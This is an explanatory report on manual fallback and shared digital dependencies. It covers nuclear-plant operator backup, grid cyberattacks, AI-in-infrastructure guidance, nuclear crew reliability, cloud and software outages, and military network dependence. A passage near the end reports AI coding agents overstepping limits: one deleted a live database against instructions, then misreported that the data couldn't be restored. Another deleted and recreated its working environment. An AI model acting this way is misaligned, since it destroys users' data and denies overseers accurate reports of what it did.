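
1. A formal human-factors evaluation shows that operators can do the job reliably and in time.
2. The equipment they use is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system.
3. They can reach that equipment during the emergency, and it works in those conditions.
4. The displays and controls give them what they need to keep the plant within safe limits.

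The second test can depend on how a manual control is wired. A manual switch does nothing if its signal passes through the failed computer, so the guidance suggests connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the defect could affect. The standby switch on the Patriot launchers in 2003 lacked this separation.

The NRC (2016) explains how a company can prove that its plant's operators have enough time to do a job. The company works out how long they have before the plant exceeds its limits and how long the job takes, including diagnosis, communication and walking to the equipment. It must also allow a margin for mistakes, which can be the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error.

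Suppose operators have 50 minutes for a job that takes 15, and correcting the worst plausible mistake would take another 10. Even with that mistake, they would finish in 25 minutes. If they had only 40 minutes, they would still finish in time, but the gap between the time available and the 15 minutes required for the job would fall from 35 minutes to 25. When that gap is under about 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and expect the company to check its estimate by at least two methods.

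The company then tests its crews in real time on a simulator that matches the plant, with no more staff than the minimum shift. Every crew has to finish within the time available, including the margin, and the crews' average time can't exceed the estimate. After approval, the company must keep monitoring whether operators can still do the job. If crews can't pass, the NRC tells the company to consider automation.

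Nobody has published comparable evidence for the human checks in a nuclear warning network. The people doing these checks would have at most half an hour before impact, so every check would fall into the group that reactor regulators examine most closely.

The NRC also allows a company to assume that the digital failure has already happened and calculate how much this raises the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radiation. Reviewers can treat the failure as not significant if the increase is less than one in a million for core damage and less than one in ten million for a large early release.

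These limits are hard to meet with people alone. Suppose an event that needs the digital controls occurs once a century and operators are the only other defence. To keep the added risk of core damage below one in a million per year, the operators would have to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. Under THERP, even low dependence gives a failure rate of at least one in 20, however careful the operators are. The plant would therefore need other automatic protection to meet the limit. It could still count its operators as a backup without meeting the limit, but they would have to pass the four tests.

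### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within about 30 minutes. They opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, a US research programme on the security of industrial equipment. The report traces the groundwork to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access. *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of an industry report, instead says the attackers began reconnaissance about six months before the blackout.

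One company first reported that it had lost 30 substations for three hours, affecting about 80,000 customers, according to SANS (a cybersecurity training organisation) and E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre). The full extent became clear only later.

The attackers had also wiped computers and damaged devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers again from their screens. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The manual controls worked because they were downstream of everything the attackers had disabled, which is where the NRC's guidance recommends putting manual controls in reactors.

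A US government alert from February 2016, *IR-ALERT-H-16-043-01AP*, reported that all three companies were still running under constrained operations. Service degraded gracefully for customers, who had power again within hours. But nearly two months later, staff were still working hard to run the grid without their normal ability to monitor and control it.

Ukraine's recovery is good evidence that manual fallback can work against an attack on software, but the conditions were fairly favourable. The substations still had switches that people could operate, the companies still had staff who knew how, and the attackers had opened the breakers without destroying the heavy equipment behind them. Power might have taken longer to restore on a more automated grid with fewer field staff. The blackout was also easier to notice than a false reading would have been.

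### The American law that followed

American senators cited the attack on Ukraine's power grid as a reason to keep some old-fashioned equipment. Angus King and Jim Risch sponsored the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. King argued that the blackout could have been worse if the Ukrainian grid hadn't relied on manual technology.

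The law created a two-year pilot programme, with up to $10 million in authorised funding, in which the US national laboratories would work with energy companies that volunteered. They would look for new kinds of weakness and test ways to isolate the most critical systems from attack, including analogue devices, purpose-built controls and physical controls. An electromechanical relay, for example, can disconnect a line when the current gets too high, and nobody can reprogram it over the internet.

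Backup can come from a person, a computer, or a simpler form of automation such as a relay. A relay acts before any crew could arrive, and it fails for different reasons from the software. But it can do only one job, and someone has to visit it to change its settings.

The law didn't require any company to install such equipment. In 2022 the Department of Energy published a strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which encourages engineers to limit the worst physical effects of a cyberattack when they first design a system. For example, they might fit a mechanical valve that releases pressure regardless of the computer's commands.

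### Rules for AI in power, water and transport

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment and power supply. The agencies behind *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) include CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and partners from Australia, Germany and Britain.

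The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends teaching them to check AI output against other evidence, including voltage readings, separate temperature or vibration sensors, and their own senses. A worker might hear that a pump is running badly when the model has missed the problem. The guidance also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

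Companies should be able to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch, and include the steps for bypassing the AI in their emergency plans. CISA also tells buyers to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to its supplier, and to keep the ability to disable its AI features.

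Older automation can be a better backup than a person. Suppose the AI fails 1% of the time and an older controller fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both then fail together 0.1% of the time. If the backup is instead a person who normally errs 1% of the time but is moderately dependent on the AI, both fail together 0.15% of the time. The older controller is the better backup even though it fails ten times as often on its own.

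CISA recommends testing the AI on separate equipment first, then on realistic hardware, and only then on the live system. Companies should keep testing after that, because a model can become less accurate as the plant changes. They should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a machine develops one real fault a year and the AI raises a false alarm every week, about 98% of its warnings will be false, and operators may stop paying attention.

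The guidance is much less demanding than the NRC's. It sets no minimum time margin and doesn't require every crew to prove in a simulator that it can take over. Its worked example, a hypothetical AI system that predicts generator breakdowns, measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment performance. None of these measures would show whether maintenance staff could still manage without the system. That may be acceptable for a tool that only suggests repairs, but a company that used the same measures for AI in direct control could report success while its staff became less able to take over.

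The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must test these systems and design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use the systems must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee them.

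However, the Act doesn't require a company to show that it can keep the water running after someone presses the stop button. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and it exempts AI used only for military purposes. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for this group until December 2027 at the latest.

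In the United States, binding rules on fallback come mainly from sector regulators and usually cover digital equipment in general, not AI in particular. A mandatory standard for the high-voltage grid, EOP-008, requires major control centres to have a backup that can take over within two hours, and to test it every year. The backup protects against a fire or an evacuation at the main centre, but not against a defect in an AI model that both centres use.

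### How the nuclear forces measure their crews

US Strategic Command also quantifies human performance. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, used a freedom of information request to obtain the command's June 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the instruction defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The measured period runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, and includes decoding, authentication and unlocking.

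The armed services collect the data. If feasible, every test flight should begin with a practice order, so that it tests the message and the crew as well as the missile. The services also grade the radio link that lets an airborne crew launch land-based missiles. A connection rate of 99% over the past year is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable.

The crews' score depends a good deal on judgment. Each service chooses its own statistical method, subject to Strategic Command's approval. One might count all past tests equally while another gives more weight to recent ones, so a submarine crew's 95% might not mean the same as a bomber crew's. The services must also judge how closely a test resembles real operations, and they can seek a waiver if they can't run enough tests. Strategic Command removed many of the numerical thresholds before releasing the document, and the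 crews' actual scores are secret, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the crews are or whether there are enough tests to show it.

Hayes objects that Strategic Command leaves the crews' score out of its main calculation. That calculation estimates the chance that a weapon will arrive by multiplying its chances of surviving until launch, working properly, getting past the enemy's defences and clearing the terrain. In Hayes's example, a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew that receives and carries out 85% of valid orders would together succeed only 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85).

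Planners may have a reason to keep the figures separate, since someone choosing a weapon for a target can reasonably start by assuming that the order gets through. But a president who saw only the 90% figure would be too confident. Hayes's combined estimate could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because multiplying the figures is valid only if the missile and the order fail independently.

The score also covers only the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because it counts only responses to valid orders. A crew that acted on every message, genuine or false, could score perfectly. Other safeguards address false orders, but the score doesn't measure whether making crews faster also makes them less careful.

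Peacetime tests are also weak evidence of how well communications would work during a nuclear attack. General Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he hadn't lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but admitted that he couldn't really explain why the old network worked so well. Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, had argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear attack. The chance of getting a message through would change from one hour to the next as aircraft moved in and out of range, batteries ran down, and explosions disrupted the radio links.

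The instruction also has no measures for AI, such as how often a model gives false warnings or what happens when software reroutes a message during a cyberattack. Hayes acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

### Proposals for reviewing AI in nuclear systems

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent check on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

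It argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions. A review could also cover intelligence and targeting software outside the nuclear network, which a test of launch crews would miss. Such reviews are limited by the reviewers' judgment and access. Governments are likely to keep the most important findings secret, so rivals and the public would have to take much of the result on trust.

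A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asks for more measurement. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and several Pentagon offices jointly write a standard assessment. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The tests would cover three things:

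- how often a model invents information, using data like those it would meet in service
- how operators behave with it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks

The second test could measure the dependence that analysts using THERP can only assume. Testers could give operators a series of warnings, make the model wrong on some of them, and count how often the operators also got those wrong. If operators missed 1% of attacks when working alone and 15% when the model had also missed them, that would match THERP's moderate level. Several hundred trials with a wrong model would be enough to distinguish a 15% miss rate from a 50% one, but too few to detect an error that occurs once in 10,000 warnings.

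The memo proposes writing a framework, so it has no pass marks yet. It recommends stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation or deterrence than for work such as modelling how warheads age. The table compares these approaches with the civilian ones.

| Approach | What people measure | What they judge | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reviews of digital controls | Crews' times on a simulator; change in accident risk | Whether a backup shares the defect; how much margin is enough | Little, since the criteria are public |
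| CISA guidance on AI | Whatever each company decides to track | Whether AI suits the job; when to switch it off | Companies need not publish results |
| Strategic Command's instruction | Crews' performance in tests; radio connections | Statistical method; realism of the tests | Crews' scores and many thresholds |
| Fail-safe reviews | No standard measure | Whether old safety assumptions still hold | Probably the main findings |
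| The FAS proposal | Model errors; operators' reactions; resistance to attack | Pass marks, which nobody has written | Probably the test data and results |

### What manual fallback costs

Keeping people ready to take over costs money every year, while the benefit may come once in decades. The cost depends heavily on the kind of readiness, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a power company gives 100 field workers four days of training a year in running substations by hand. At $500 a day, the 400 days cost $200,000 a year. Keeping one person at each of 30 substations around the clock would take 5,040 hours a week, or 126 full-time workers. At the same daily rate, they would cost about $16 million a year, roughly 80 times as much.

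Suppose that an attack cuts off 225,000 customers once in 50 years, and that trained crews shorten the blackout from 24 hours to four. That saves 4.5 million customer-hours per attack, or 90,000 a year on average. The training costs about $2.20 per customer-hour saved, while the permanent staff would cost about $180 even if they achieved the same result. Training looks like good value in this example, but only if the company also keeps switches that people can operate and enough vehicles and staff to reach them.

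Human backup also requires equipment, which adds to its cost. After a tsunami cut off all power at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the NRC ordered every US plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanent power sources. Plants now plan to use their installed equipment first, then backup equipment stored on site, then supplies from elsewhere. All of it needs storage, maintenance and people who know how to connect it.

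A fallback may also do less than the system it replaces. When British air traffic staff had to process flight plans by hand in 2023, airlines and their passengers bore much of the cost of the lost capacity. A hospital or army headquarters that expects a similar drop has to decide beforehand which work to do first. It can stockpile printed records or fuel, but keeping many trained people in reserve is expensive.

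Some of this spending also helps in normal times. The NRC warns that operators in highly automated plants may have too little to do, which makes them less attentive. Regular manual work can keep them alert and let managers discover missing tools or outdated instructions before an emergency. Manual work also creates chances for error, so a company might do most of its practice on a simulator and only occasionally switch off the automation on live equipment.

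The power company in the example above pays for the training, but its customers bear most of the cost of a long blackout. A company that considers only its own accounts will therefore tend to spend too little on fallback, which is a reason for regulators to require fallback rather than rely on voluntary guidance.

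## How do shared clouds and software turn one fault into an economy-wide outage?

A company can train its staff, test its own backups and still stop work because a supplier has failed. If thousands of other companies use the same supplier, they all stop too. They mostly share four things:

- **Clouds** are data centres that companies rent instead of running their own computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about three-fifths of the world market in 2025.
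- **Software updates** can reach millions of machines within minutes, often before anyone at the receiving end has looked at them.
- **Identity systems** check who is logging in and what they may do. When one stops, the computers behind it may work perfectly, but nobody can use them.
- **Timing signals** from navigation satellites keep phone masts, power grids and stock exchanges in step.

If ten airlines keep their booking systems in one data centre, that data centre becomes a part in series with every one of them.

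### Hubs and cascades

To study how networks break, physicists have deleted their nodes, which may be computers, power stations or whole companies. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared networks whose nodes all have roughly the same number of links with networks in which a few hubs have a great many. In the network with hubs, deleting the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average number of steps between any two nodes, while deleting 5% at random left it unchanged because nearly all the deleted nodes had few links.

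They repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each of them a network. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes, about 155, did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the 155 best-connected ones more than tripled it.

A network with hubs can therefore run for years through everyday breakdowns, but this record is little evidence of what would happen if a hub failed.

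*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations controlled by computers and the computers they supply with electricity. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. When some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This cuts other computers off from the main group, so they also stop, and so do the power stations that depend on them. The failures spread back and forth until they stop or no working nodes are left.

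In a mathematical model of randomly wired networks with an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two networks that depend on each other both collapse after losing about 39%. The collapse is sudden, with the core still holding about 31% of the original nodes until a slightly larger loss destroys it. Hubs protect a single network against random losses but make the pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

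Amazon's cloud had a cascade of this general kind in October 2025. Two automated programs updating the same address record interfered with each other and left it blank, so other software couldn't find a widely used database in Amazon's Virginia region. Many of Amazon's own services relied on that database. Engineers restored access to it within about three hours, but the system that managed Amazon's servers then jammed under a backlog, and full recovery took most of the day.

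Both models leave out a lot. Buldyrev and colleagues assume random wiring and exactly one partner for each node, with no batteries or generators to stop failures from spreading. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, acknowledges that robustness nearly always depends on how a network behaves over time as well as on its layout, but it covers only layout. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) adds that experts know of several caveats to the result about hubs, which have received much less attention than the result itself. Perhaps the most important omission for real outages is that nodes in these models can only disappear, while real nodes can also send out bad data, which allows a small node to do as much harm as a hub.

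### NotPetya, 2017: backups that copied one another

On 27 June 2017, attackers sent destructive software, now called NotPetya, through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by stealing passwords and using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It demanded a ransom, but paying didn't bring the data back.

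Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had about 150 servers around the world that checked employees' logins. Each synchronised its copy of the same directory with the others, so Maersk could lose several without trouble. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Staff carried its data to Britain by plane and rebuilt the network from it.

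The directory had around 150 copies and, apart from a lucky power cut, no independent backup.

Maersk's chairman said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Shipping volumes fell by only about 20% in the meantime because staff took bookings and tracked containers by hand. Ukraine's grid operators had also relied on manual work after the 2015 attack. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

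### CrowdStrike, 2024: quick to spread, slow to repair

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally crashed customers' Windows computers with a routine update to the program that watches them for intruders. The update referred to a 21st item in a list, but the program had only 20, and CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch. Because the program ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

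CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows computers. The effect was disproportionate to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

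A crashed computer couldn't download the repair, so in many cases someone had to go to it, start it in a special mode and delete a file. If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes to fix, the work would total about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,000 people working for a year. Some machines took much longer. Companies had automated how they installed updates but not how they recovered from a bad one. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines first.

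### Amazon's data centres, 2026: losing two zones out of three

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with its own power, cooling and network connections. Zones are far enough apart that a fire or flood in one shouldn't reach the next, but near enough to exchange data within a few thousandths of a second. This lets customers keep live copies of their systems in several zones at once. Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones.

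On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain without hitting it directly. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from putting out fires. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region were badly impaired. Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

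The number of zones matters because Amazon designed services such as its main storage system to survive the loss of one. Many databases also accept a change only when a majority of their copies agree, which prevents two halves of a broken network from recording conflicting data. With three copies, two can keep accepting changes without the third, but one alone can't, because it has no way to detect whether the others have failed or only lost contact. The third zone was still running, but some services in it failed because they depended on the other two.

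Suppose each of three zones is out of action one day in 1,000. If the zones fail independently, at least two will be out on the same day about three times in a million days, or once in 900 years. Independence is a reasonable assumption for fires and burst pipes, but not for attacks, because an enemy with a map and several drones can hit more than one zone on the same day.

Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and warned that recovery would take a long time. Moving was easiest for customers who already had copies there. A bank whose regulator requires its data to stay in the country may not have been allowed to keep copies in other regions.

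The damage is confirmed, but the reasons for the strikes and their military effects are less clear. Fars, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to expose the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran's stated motive doesn't show that these buildings did any such work. It also isn't publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military operation.

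### November 2026: six failures in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large organisations had serious outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) and *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) report most of the explanations below.

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Email down in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours |
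| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A new router that set off a flood of messages | Nearly all US departures halted |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | Customers of Chase and Wells Fargo couldn't get at their money |
| United Airlines | 16 November | An internal system outage | Delayed departures |
| Apple | 17 November | A faulty internal update | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store disrupted |
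| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | "Routine maintenance" | Classified internal network down |

The FAA's fault began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress technicians had tried and failed to install a new device there on 21 October. On 13 November the device still wouldn't configure properly because its fibre-optic line had a flaw, but a technician forced the installation through. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, which then spread through the network. Bedford has put the rate at 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds.

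Radar and radio signals began to cut in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the primary and backup lines. The backups did not help because the flood reached them too. The FAA stopped departures at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and resumed them at 8:15 pm, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Delays and cancellations lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

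The device in El Dorado did so much harm because it kept transmitting, as the faulty launch centre in Wyoming had done in 2010. Under the hub model, the loss of the device alone should hardly have mattered.

The companies involved disagree about who was to blame. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made this worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sold the new device, replied that the device wasn't a router and had worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate, as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. L3Harris points out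 that it has completed thousands of similar upgrades without disrupting flights, but few of those can have combined incompatible equipment, a flawed line and a forced installation.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, disclosed little about the outage. It described a "temporary degradation", and its statement in Toropin and Tucker (2026), *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, added that its systems had "multiple layers of redundancy" and that critical work continued. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to work on PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Other sources told CBS News that the agency had been patching security flaws in PHP (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

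While restarting the network, managers had staff arrive in shifts because logging in strains it more than anything else, a source said in Matishak (2026), *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. If everyone had logged in at once, the network might have gone down again. It appeared to be fixed by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

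The table compares these outages, taken together, with the other three events.

| Event | Cause | Reach | Time to recover | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious software sent through an update | Companies in dozens of countries | Ten days to reinstall Maersk's computers | Over $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million computers | Hours to more than a week | $5.4 billion for large US companies |
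| Drone strikes, 2026 | Physical attack | Two of three UAE zones and a site in Bahrain | Prolonged | No reliable public total |
| November 2026 | Several separate faults | Email users worldwide, 1.5 million air passengers, bank customers | Hours to about three days | No reliable public total |

The two cost figures count different things, so they don't show that NotPetya was twice as harmful as the CrowdStrike update.

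### Did AI have anything to do with it?

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the November outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Clayton also saw no signs of a cyberattack, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). The stated causes support the view that the outages were not linked, since a router in Arkansas and a bug at a bank have no obvious connection.

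Clusters of failures, like these six in six days, are more common than people expect. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about broken services, counts an outage as large if one company receives more than 50,000 American reports in a day. This happens a little more than once a week, and that week had four. If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more would happen by chance about once a year. Mark Giles, whose company runs Downdetector, told Gioino that it looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

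Giles's figures are also some evidence that outages aren't completely independent. Two other weeks in the past year had more than four outages, but if outages were independent, such a week would happen only about once every three or four years. One was Christmas week, so heavy demand may partly explain this.

Senator Mark Warner instead attributes outages to rushed patches. AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can fix them, and attackers can use the same tools. Companies therefore hurry out patches, which can break the systems they were supposed to protect. If he is right, AI would be a common cause of outages that share no faulty part.

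Outages could become much more common if AI finds more software flaws for companies to patch. Suppose a company installs 20 patches a month, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. It can expect one outage about every four years. If AI finds five times as many flaws, the company has to install 100 patches a month, and if hurrying doubles the risk of each patch, it can expect an outage every five months.

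But the November outages are weak evidence for this. Of the six, only the NSA's has a reported link to patching security flaws, and Matishak found that nobody had said publicly whether a person or an AI had discovered the flaw. Microsoft's trouble began with a fix, though not necessarily a security fix. The trend Warner describes may well be real without explaining most of that week's outages. Downdetector only records complaints, so its data can't settle the question.

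Delaying updates also carries risk. NotPetya did so much damage partly because many organisations hadn't installed a patch more than three months old. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, suffered because they received a faulty update immediately. A company that tests each patch on a few machines for a day before installing it everywhere avoids most of the risk of a bad update, but gives attackers an extra day to exploit the flaw. If AI can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, that day becomes much more dangerous.

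### What AI adds to the dependence

AI models mostly run in the same few clouds as everything else, so a single outage can cut a company off from both its records and its AI.

Switching to a rival model may also fail when everyone tries it at once. Suppose two suppliers of equal size each use 80% of their computing capacity. If one goes down, the other has room for only a quarter of the failed supplier's work. A test by one company on an ordinary day wouldn't reveal this shortage.

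Financial regulators have looked at such dependence more closely than most, since a bank that can't make payments soon causes trouble for other banks. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the AI model providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in October 2025 about reliance on a few suppliers of AI chips, clouds and models, and found that many authorities lacked the data to monitor it. Shared dependence could also cause harm without an outage, because banks with similar models might react to the same news in the same way and all sell at once.

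Regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers directly. In November 2025 the European Union's financial authorities named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, including the European arms of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet used them on any company, and called for stress tests based on an AI failure. Supervision can force a supplier to test its recovery plans and report failures, but it can't give banks a fourth or fifth large cloud to move to.

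AI agents add another risk because they can change systems as well as answer questions. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite an instruction to change nothing, and then wrongly told the customer that the data couldn't be restored. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's Kiro, another coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 when it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed the permissions an engineer had given the agent and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in part of China.

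Amazon has a point, since a person with the same permissions could have done the same thing. But an agent can do it in seconds, and a company may be running hundreds of copies with the same faults. These cases were small, and no one has reported that any of the four events in the table above began with an AI agent.

### If satellite time failed

The Global Positioning System (GPS), best known for navigation, also provides very accurate time from clocks on its satellites. Few of the people who depend on this timing know that they do. Mobile networks use it to stop neighbouring masts from interfering with each other, grid operators use it to compare readings from distant points, and banks use it to put trades in the order they happened.

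A 2019 study by the research institute RTI for NIST estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, and more in the planting season, when farmers use it to steer tractors. In 2023 the consultancy London Economics estimated that a week without satellite navigation and timing would cost Britain £7.6 billion. That is about 15% of Britain's normal weekly output, while the American figure is under 2% of daily output. Britain can't plausibly be that much more dependent, so the gap must come largely from the studies' different methods. Both figures include losses from navigation, so timing accounts for only part of each.

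Users can buy backup clocks that keep time when the satellite signal is lost. Many phone masts and exchanges have them, and they stay accurate enough for hours or days. A wrong signal is harder to handle than a missing one, because a receiver will keep using the satellite's time unless someone has programmed it to compare that time with its own clock. In January 2016, a mistake made while retiring an old satellite caused others to broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second. Some telecoms equipment raised alarms for hours, and digital radio broadcasts in Britain were disrupted. Wartime jamming can cause similar trouble for civilians nearby.

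### Are big clouds still safer than what they replaced?

Large outages attract attention, but when one company's own server fails, only its customers notice, and nobody adds up such failures. A fair comparison between shared clouds and companies' own servers would have to count them.

The available evidence suggests that reliability is improving. Gioino reports that outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, the share of operators who had an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. Big cloud companies can afford spare equipment, specialist engineers and round-the-clock monitoring that small firms can't. Old private systems can also fail badly. Bedford called the FAA's network, which L3Harris has run since 2002, a "patchwork".

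But this evidence is indirect. Neither source compares the same companies before and after they moved to a cloud, and the Uptime Institute's surveys cover data centres of every kind. A typical small business probably loses fewer hours a year to outages in a large cloud than it did with its own server, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Even a large gain in reliability may not help everyone. Suppose a town has ten pharmacies, each with its own computer system that is down for 20 hours a year at random times. All ten would practically never be down together, so customers could nearly always walk to one that was working. If all ten move to one cloud that is down for only four hours a year, each pharmacy has a fifth of the downtime, which is good for its owner. But during those four hours the town has no working pharmacy, unless the staff can still dispense from paper.

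## Do networks make a military easier to defeat or harder?

Units that share a picture of the battlefield can hit more targets with fewer weapons. But if they can no longer fight without that picture, their enemy has an obvious first target. The American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider called this the capability-vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security.

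One of Schneider's examples is the SA-3, an old Soviet air-defence missile. With its original analogue radar, it had an advertised 50% chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raised that to between 72% and 99%. The upgraded radar can also receive targets from other sensors, but an attacker can hack its software and network. Its operators need less training, so they may not notice if someone manipulates the display. In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace and Syria's air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut down the upgraded systems, though nobody has confirmed this.

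### Three types of state

Schneider sorts states by how well they could fight without their digital systems.

- **Digitally independent** states hardly use them. Their weapons work alone and their orders travel by radio or cable. Schneider's examples are Cuba and Zimbabwe.
- **Digitally enabled** states use networks but can manage without them. A radar crew might receive targets over a data link, for instance, and go back to finding its own if the link failed. Most states are in this group.
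- **Digitally dependent** states plan their campaigns around the network and have given up the older methods. In 2016 Schneider thought that few states, if any, had gone this far, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China might be heading there.

A weaker enemy has good reason to attack a dependent state's networks at the start of a war, because it will probably lose if they keep working. The dependent state knows this, so it has reason to strike even earlier and destroy the weapons that threaten its networks. A crisis could then turn into a war that neither government had planned. An enabled state would lose less in such an attack, so both sides would have less reason to strike early.

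The table puts invented odds on this.

| Type of state | Chance of winning with its network | Chance without it | Chance if an early attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No network | 45% | 45% |
| Enabled | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
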